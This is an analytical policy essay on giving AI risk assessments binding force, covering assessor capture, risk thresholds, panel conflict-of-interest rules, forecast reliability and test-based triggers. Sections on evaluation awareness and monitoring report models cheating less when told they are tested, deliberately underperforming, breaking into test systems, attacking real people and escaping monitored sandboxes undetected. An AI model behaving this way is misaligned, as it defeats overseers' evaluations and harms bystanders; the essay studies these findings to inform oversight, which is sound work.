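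Higher stakes also lead to more pressure, though not always on the assessor. Doctors' groups and drug companies that opposed the Medicare payment board could lobby Congress to abolish it and didn't need to persuade the actuary to change a forecast. The statisticians whose inflation figures set Social Security payments are also partly protected from pressure, because they follow a published method and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing if they departed from it.

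The evidence that pressure changes findings is mixed. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. The study supports the claim about findings only indirectly, because businesses may have sent better evidence and because a rule is a decision rather than a finding.

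Lurie and colleagues came closer to the question in a 2006 study of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At 73% of the 221 meetings they examined, at least one voting participant had disclosed a financial conflict of interest. Certain types of conflict were weakly related to how people voted, but removing everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote. The finding is fairly reassuring about disclosed conflicts on large committees, but it doesn't show whether conflicted members swayed their colleagues before the vote.

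The evidence from the trigger cases is also mixed. The White House slanted its deficit forecasts, but the base-closure commissions listed bases for closure even in the districts of powerful members of Congress. This is probably because the forecasters, unlike the commissioners, worked for someone who wanted a particular answer.

The claim that advice avoids capture is the weakest of the four. The OTA avoided most contentious subjects after the missile defence quarrel, and the German office left nuclear power stations out of its blackout study. Britain's climate advisers were more likely to have their advice accepted when they left out delivery targets. Critics can't check omissions like these against later events, as they can a distorted forecast. A binding trigger can at least force the assessor to address the question. After the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling, the EPA could delay deciding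 whether greenhouse gases endangered the public, but it could not lawfully refuse to decide.

People who favour binding assessments can also reply that politicians can ignore a powerless body or close it with almost no consequences, as Congress closed the OTA. This is a fair point about advice, but it doesn't show that power would protect a body, because Congress also abolished the Medicare payment board.

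If experts only advise, officials keep the power to halt AI models, and companies can lobby officials too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the episode because officials made both decisions at their own discretion rather than through a process set out in statute. If a trigger had required a published finding, outsiders could have checked that finding.

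### How sure is sure enough?

Capture matters more where a finding involves value judgements, because a biased assessor can then change the result without getting any fact wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that all science involves such judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much more evidence that the drug is safe, because a mistake about it would be ethically much worse.

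A little arithmetic shows what this means for an AI threshold. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and F the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping the model has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If releasing a dangerous model is four times as bad as stopping a safe one, the threshold is 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

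Suppose two members of the EU's scientific panel agree that there is a 10% chance that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. One thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad. If each votes for the option with the lower expected harm, the first will oppose an alert and the second will support it, even though they agree about the science. The AI Act's standard, "reason to suspect", requires less than proof, but it doesn't specify how much less.

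The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. His view resembles the Red Book's distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, and the case for a legislature setting the threshold. If Parliament has fixed the threshold at 5%, a panel that estimates 10% needn't make a further value judgement about the two kinds of error.

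Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a concrete example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Three sets of pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats and counted different numbers of tumours. The group that found the fewest was working for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin. Some slides were hard to classify, so the counts could differ without anyone lying.

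People who grade a model's answers to questions about making pathogens face borderline cases of the same kind. A legislature can set the threshold, but it can't decide in advance how to grade every answer. Under Jeffrey's reply, elected politicians would therefore make the largest value judgement, while experts would still make many small ones. That seems a considerable gain, because outsiders can check the small choices by having a second group grade the same answers without knowing the first group's results.

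### Is neutral assessment a myth?

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation in science policy, made a broader complaint in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), arguing that the OTA encouraged a misleading belief in objective policy analysis. Its reports usually recommended nothing, but someone still had to choose the question, the effects to study and the options to compare, and those choices involved values that the reports tended to hide. Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte make a similar case in *Breaking the Myth of Neutrality* (2019), urging assessors to acknowledge the politics in their work.

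TAB had practical reasons for leaving nuclear power stations out of the blackout study, but the choice was not neutral, because it affected which side could use the report. An assessor who treats every option fairly can still favour someone by choosing which options to include.

Sclove wanted ordinary citizens to help make these choices, as they had at the Danish Board of Technology's consensus conferences. This would reduce the influence of the experts' own profession. But value judgements would remain, because someone still has to recruit and brief the citizens and choose the experts they question. Involving citizens also takes time, which an AI panel assessing a new model may not have.

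Defenders of neutral assessment can accept most of this criticism. They need only claim that neutrality is a matter of degree and that some ways of handling values are better than others. Douglas herself thinks values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not replace evidence. By that rule, a panel member may ask for stronger proof of safety because a pandemic would be terrible, but may not report a higher probability of one to get the model banned. Bimber's account of the OTA suggests a more practical defence, that an office answering to rival parties has to produce work they can all use, whether or not perfect objectivity exists.

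I find no general answer in these arguments for a body whose overseers disagree about risk itself. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* points out that UN member states tolerate very different levels of risk, yet expects the panel to stay neutral on which policies to adopt. The panel can accommodate those differences and stay neutral as long as it only describes risks. If it had to apply one threshold worldwide, it would have to choose some countries' tolerance over others'. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, argues that even a descriptive report can't be politically neutral when it covers a technology that a few billionaires own.

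### What AI companies control

AI assessors depend on the industry they assess more than most assessors do. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), found that about 70% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. By 2021, companies were building 96% of the largest AI models, up from 11% in 2010. An outside panel usually can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and many of the people who best understand the tests work or have worked for a developer.

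For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine the management of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules, lopsided rules or none at all. These are a small group's impressions, not measurements of influence, but most of the methods the experts described would work on an advisory panel as well as on a regulator.

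The UN panel's first report shows how hard it is to avoid relying on AI companies' evidence. Tucker and colleagues note that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on developers and people close to them for evidence of what AI can do. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. The panel has no right to test models, so it can discount the companies' figures but can seldom replace them.

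*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a way to hear from industry without giving it control. The main expert committee would exclude anyone with current industry or government ties, though former employees could join. Companies could advise the committee through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. The UN did not adopt this design.

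### Conflict-of-interest rules

The EU panel has much stricter rules about industry ties than the UN panel.

| | EU scientific panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | Barred during their term | Allowed, with at most two members from any one employer |
| Declarations of interest | Required and published | Required, but with no duty to publish them |
| Ties that members must declare | Their own and relevant ones of close family | Financial, professional and personal interests |
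| Penalty for breaking the rules | Possible dismissal | None in the founding resolution |

An earlier draft of the EU rules required panel members to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), but the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. The European Commission's ban applies only during a member's term, so someone could leave a company just before joining the panel and return just after. That may be worth accepting to get expertise, and former employees are not always friendly to their old employers.

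The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted tighter screening. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* replied, in effect, that the best experts often have industry research grants or testing contracts, and that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties. This argument is more persuasive for a panel that writes reports than for one that votes on alerts, because a few members can decide whether an alert gets the 31 votes it needs.

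The EU rules protect the panel less well from the Commission. Article 68 of the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission appoints them, and it appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also helps run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The office can dismiss members who break the independence rules. Nothing suggests that the office has abused these powers, but the panel would depend on the office's staff to arrange its meetings even when its findings could embarrass the office.

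Governments tightened the conflict-of-interest disclosure rule for the UN's AI panel as they negotiated. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

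Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that the panel's report contained no declarations of its members' interests. The report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that could exclude members from work where they had a conflict of interest. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them.

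Funding ties are hard to escape in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the complaint, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared donor is a weaker link than a salary, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that alleged conflicts can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

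Companies can also influence the officials who receive a scientific panel's advice, and strict rules for the panel do little to prevent this. Common Dreams reported in July that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening a separate AI commission, with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, as a co-chair and Amazon's chief executive among its members. Haeck (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that the European Commission's president drew criticism for choosing the chair of Siemens as an adviser on industrial AI.

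### The fight over UN appointments

Governments have already fought over who sits on the UN panel, though it can't bind any of them. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

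The disagreement began with the panel's design. According to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so he knew the talks well but had taken a side in them. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

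Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution left them out. Britain's representative urged the panel's new members to settle how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings. That protects the panel's conclusions from governments, but the secretary-general still drew up the list of members and governments approved it. If the panel's findings could halt a model, governments would have much more reason to fight over that list.

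### Does the UN's definition of AI hide the developers?

In July 2026 critics accused the UN panel of taking sides in how it defined AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

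Salvaggio thinks the panel tried to be neutral but made a political choice, because a definition that leaves out developers draws attention away from their responsibility. He also argues that warnings about powerful, unpredictable AI serve as free advertising for the companies that make it.

The criticism is partly right, because wording can steer attention and governments may copy a UN definition into their own policies. But a definition of AI doesn't decide who is liable for it. The AI Act's definition doesn't mention developers either, yet the Act imposes duties on them because it defines "provider" separately. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage from the UN report that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". A warning that helps a company's marketing may still hurt its business, since it can support rules that would stop the company from releasing a model.

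The dispute returned with the panel's first thematic brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach at Hugging Face mainly as a failure to align AI models with human intentions, and gave too little attention to OpenAI's oversight and legal liability. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents pursued a goal nobody intended and their environment allowed it. In a binding system, though, a finding that a model is dangerous might trigger a duty to fix or withdraw it, whereas a finding that a company failed to contain it might lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Experts who agreed on what happened in the breach could still disagree about which finding to make, and their choice would determine what the company had to do.

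## Are AI risk forecasts reliable enough to trigger obligations?

Forecasts of AI risk are reliable enough to trigger modest obligations, such as further testing, but too uncertain to justify banning a model on their own. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and experts give very different odds of a catastrophe. Direct tests of what a model can do are better evidence, although newer models increasingly show signs of detecting that they are being tested, which could skew the results.

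### Compute, capability or probability?

A trigger needs something to measure, and the easiest candidate is training compute, for which the EU's AI Act sets its threshold of 10^25 operations. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations with a rough rule: multiply the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then multiply by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

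6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

which is nearly four times the threshold. An inspector could also look at the chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their peak speed, would need about a month to perform 10^25 operations, and a company would struggle to hide that. Developers plan these runs in advance, so a compute trigger can apply before the model exists.

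But compute is only loosely related to danger. DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest freely downloadable models when it appeared in December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, and DeepSeek didn't need to evade the rules to stay below it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

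A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger more closely. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) write in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a useful test should resemble real conditions, detect changes in performance, bear on the specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. Other testers with access to the model can check a result by repeating the test.

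Scores can still be too low or too high. A company that wants a low score can give the model too few attempts or withhold tools that real users would have. A score can be too high because the model memorised the answers during training, or because it cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

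An estimated probability of harm comes closest to what politicians care about, because it also accounts for who might misuse a model and whether other defences would stop them. It is the hardest of the three to check. People can score weather forecasters on thousands of days, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters. Suppose a panel says that each new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the panel were right, there would still be a 36% chance that twenty models in a row caused none. That chance would fall below 5% only after 59 models, and by then the early models would be a poor guide to the later ones.

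Whoever supplies the probability can skew it, as the White House budget office did with its deficit forecasts. Many assessments also use words where a trigger would need numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend.) The IPCC uses the same phrase for any chance below 10%, so a trigger based on that phrase would treat a 9% risk and a 1% risk alike.

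Outside review of such claims is still limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the company's document and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.

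| Input | How outsiders can check it | How a company could game it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compare the model's size, its data and the chips used | Train a smaller model and add computation after training | Only loosely related to danger |
| Measured capability | Repeat the test independently | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | The model may behave differently in a test |
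| Probability of harm | Score the forecaster over many past predictions | Choose convenient assumptions or friendly forecasters | Too few disasters to score |

### How have predictions of AI progress fared?

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, but it scored 50%. They came closer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where they predicted 57% and the best model scored about 68%.

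In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. Several AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute checked four of the tournament's AI benchmark questions in 2025. Neither group had done well on them, though experts had done better. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

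Forecasters can extrapolate trends instead of asking people for predictions, but trends can change. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces an analysis in which this length doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months from October 2024. Over two years, the slower rate implies a 12-fold increase and the faster one a 37-fold increase. A forecast based on the earlier trend could therefore be too low by a factor of three within the time it takes to pass a law.

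Forecasters have overestimated AI as well. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and specialists in economics and machine learning expected savings of nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. But it shows that people who correctly expect higher test scores can still misjudge what happens when someone uses the model, which a forecast of harm has to predict.

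A study of biological risk published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025 comes closest to what a trigger would need. The institute asked 46 biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they supposed that an AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most thought this ability would not arrive until after 2030, but tests run for the study suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had it in April 2025.

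The experts' timing was off by at least five years, but that error would not have affected a trigger tied to the test result. A legislature writing such a trigger would still have had to accept the fivefold increase in risk without verification, because nobody has been able to check it.

### How far do experts disagree about severe risks?

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance of the worst outcomes by 2100.

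| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, and hardly changed their minds. The 2025 check didn't settle their disagreement either, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how worried they were about extinction.

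AI researchers disagree among themselves just as much. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the exact question, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Wording also shifted other forecasts by decades. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two questions are close to equivalent.

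Economic forecasts vary just as widely. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. In a recent survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, the median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, and only about 2% even when respondents were told to assume rapid AI progress.

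Suppose a law required a government to act if its panel put the risk of extinction from AI this century above 1%. A panel of typical experts from the tournament would have triggered the law and a panel of typical superforecasters would not have, so whoever chose the panel would have largely decided whether the government had to act. Questions about one model over the next year should be easier to answer because they depend less on guesses about the rest of the century, but forecasters would probably still disagree.

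### When a model suspects a test

Capability tests avoid much of this disagreement if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but that assumption is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AISI on 2 December 2026, reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had expected oversight to get harder, but that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they anticipated.

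The 96% figure does not show how often awareness of a test changes behavior, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic found internal evidence that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect.

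One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to inform the model that it was in a benchmark cut the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, testers would see only about a fifth of a model's usual cheating when it recognised that it was being tested.

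That experiment concerns how a model chooses to behave. In a test of whether a model *can* help build a weapon, the model might do badly on purpose. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models could do this when told to, but there was no evidence yet of them trying it spontaneously. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could tell its model to underperform.

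If a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens evidence from its bad behaviour much less than evidence from its good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In re-runs, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

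### What is an alarm worth?

Suppose a test triggers obligations whenever it flags a model as dangerous. In an invented but plausible example, 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would then flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). Of the 830 models it didn't flag, 20 would be dangerous, or 2.4%.

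Suppose a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a needless intervention, a value judgement that a legislature could make in advance. Intervening then leads to less expected harm when the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The chance is far above that threshold when the test raises an alarm and below it when there is no alarm, so the government should intervene if there is an alarm and not otherwise.

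Now suppose that models learn to recognise the test, so it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones. An alarm still means a 31% chance of danger. But 60 of the 870 models that pass are now dangerous. That is 6.9%, which is above 4.8%, so a clean result no longer justifies doing nothing.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 47% | 31% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 2.4% | 6.9% |
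| Cost of following the test | 490 | 1,290 |
| Cost of intervening on every model | 900 | 900 |

This comparison treats each missed danger as being as bad as 20 needless interventions. Across all 1,000 models, following the good test leads to 90 needless interventions and 20 missed dangers, which together are as bad as 490 needless interventions. The total for following the weakened test is 1,290, which is worse than the 900 from ignoring the test and intervening every time. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 60% of dangerous models before following it is better than always intervening.

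The decision depends heavily on the 10% starting figure, which experts can't agree on. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a model that doesn't trigger the weakened test's alarm has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, and one that does has a 3.9% chance. Both are below the threshold for intervening. A government would therefore intervene on every model if it started from 10% and on none if it started from 1%, whatever the test result. So governments still need a forecast when they have a test, and the worse the test is, the more the decision depends on that forecast.

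### What the arithmetic leaves out

Lost trust is probably the biggest factor this comparison leaves out. Even with the good test, 90 of the 170 alarms are false, and the companies involved will publicize them. If politicians come to override half of all alarms, 60 dangerous models get through instead of 20, the same number as with the weakened test.

Some evidence from weather forecasting suggests that people take warnings less seriously after false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Ministers may dismiss AI warnings more readily than residents dismiss tornado warnings, because they are in less immediate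 danger and AI companies can lobby them not to act.

The example also treats danger as yes-or-no and every intervention as equally burdensome and fully effective. Real interventions range from a request for documents to a ban, and a less burdensome one is justified at a lower probability of danger. Halting a model may also prevent useful work, such as finding drugs, and may not prevent the harm if a foreign rival releases something similar the next week.

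Retesting is also missing. If a second test were as good as the first and made its errors independently, two alarms would mean an 88% chance of danger, and two tests without an alarm would mean about 0.5%. That would be a strong reason to make the first alarm trigger another test instead of a ban. But two tests that a model can detect will tend to fail together, so a second test without an alarm would lower the chance of danger much less than this calculation suggests.

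### Evidence that comes too late

Waiting for better evidence before acting has a risk, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an "evidence dilemma" in its July 2026 report. Governments need evidence to make serious decisions about AI, but evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late for those decisions. The panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies, calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". UN secretary-general António Guterres, who is free to recommend them, told governments at the launch "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

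The panel lists ways to get evidence sooner, including tests in realistic environments, tools for inspecting a model's internals, and tracking how models behave after release. Each helps, but the last depends on catching misbehaviour. AISI had models try to escape from the weakest of its simulated secure environments while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about one run in six. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

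Critics tend to underrate the case for waiting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a credible forecast needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that predictions of extinction from AI have neither. Early warnings have also been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 was far less capable than today's models. If a law had turned OpenAI's initial judgement into a ban, undoing it might have taken years.

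European law gives some support to this caution because EU measures must be proportionate. Roughly, they have to work, no lighter measure would work as well, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, apply this principle to the tests that regulators demand, and suggest starting with cheap ones. One hacking test, for instance, shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the regulator can stop there. A model that passes goes on to harder and more expensive tests. The scheme is sensible, but it assumes that a model fails because it lacks the ability. A model that failed on purpose would avoid the harder tests after only the first and weakest one.

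Waiting to act makes most sense when a mistake can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, so a regulator who acts late can still limit the damage. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so in that case waiting is close to accepting the risk.

Waiting also produces evidence only if someone collects it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. People who distrust forecasts therefore also have reason to want a rule that compels testing, because without one the better evidence they are waiting for may never reach a government. The worked example gives a rough estimate of the rule's value. The good test reduces the total loss across 1,000 models from 900 to 490, so requiring it is worthwhile if the burden of each test is less than about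 two-fifths that of a needless intervention. If the intervention is a 90-day suspension, a two-week test would probably qualify. The weakened test would not be worth requiring, however small its burden.

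## How could AI assessments be given binding force?

Legislators could make AI assessments binding by specifying in advance which dangers require action and what must happen when experts find them. Few current proposals do both. Most require companies to publish plans or submit to tests, but leave officials free to ignore the results. Existing law outside the United States and China is similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22% of the provisions it examined are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions it covers requires developers to have general-purpose models evaluated.

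### Promises that companies write for themselves

The first triggers for AI were company promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes three of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" in similar circumstances. Sanders's office complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out a danger, though adding safeguards costs a company far less than pausing.

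Competition also weakens these promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The companies can reasonably argue that a careful company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a careless one, but that is also a reason for a law that applies to all of them.

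California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI assessments some binding force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. If a company's framework promises to delay a dangerous model, the company is now legally required to do so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

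The company still sets its own thresholds, and it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment exposes them to penalties that a vague one would not.

### A compulsory test with no consequence

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would move testing from AI companies to the Department of Energy. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU threshold, would have to join the department's testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A company that failed to cooperate could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

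The results would not bind anyone, but the department would give the company a formal report and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, updated every year. If the tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company that had cooperated fully could still release it immediately. The bill doesn't require the tests to finish before the release. Hawley and Blumenthal say their purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation, so their programme resembles the OTA with the added power to demand models from companies.

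Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the plan a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to become active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money. Opponents of the OTA made the same prediction in 1970, and it proved wrong. But the OTA could not demand anything from companies, so its history is only weak reassurance. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

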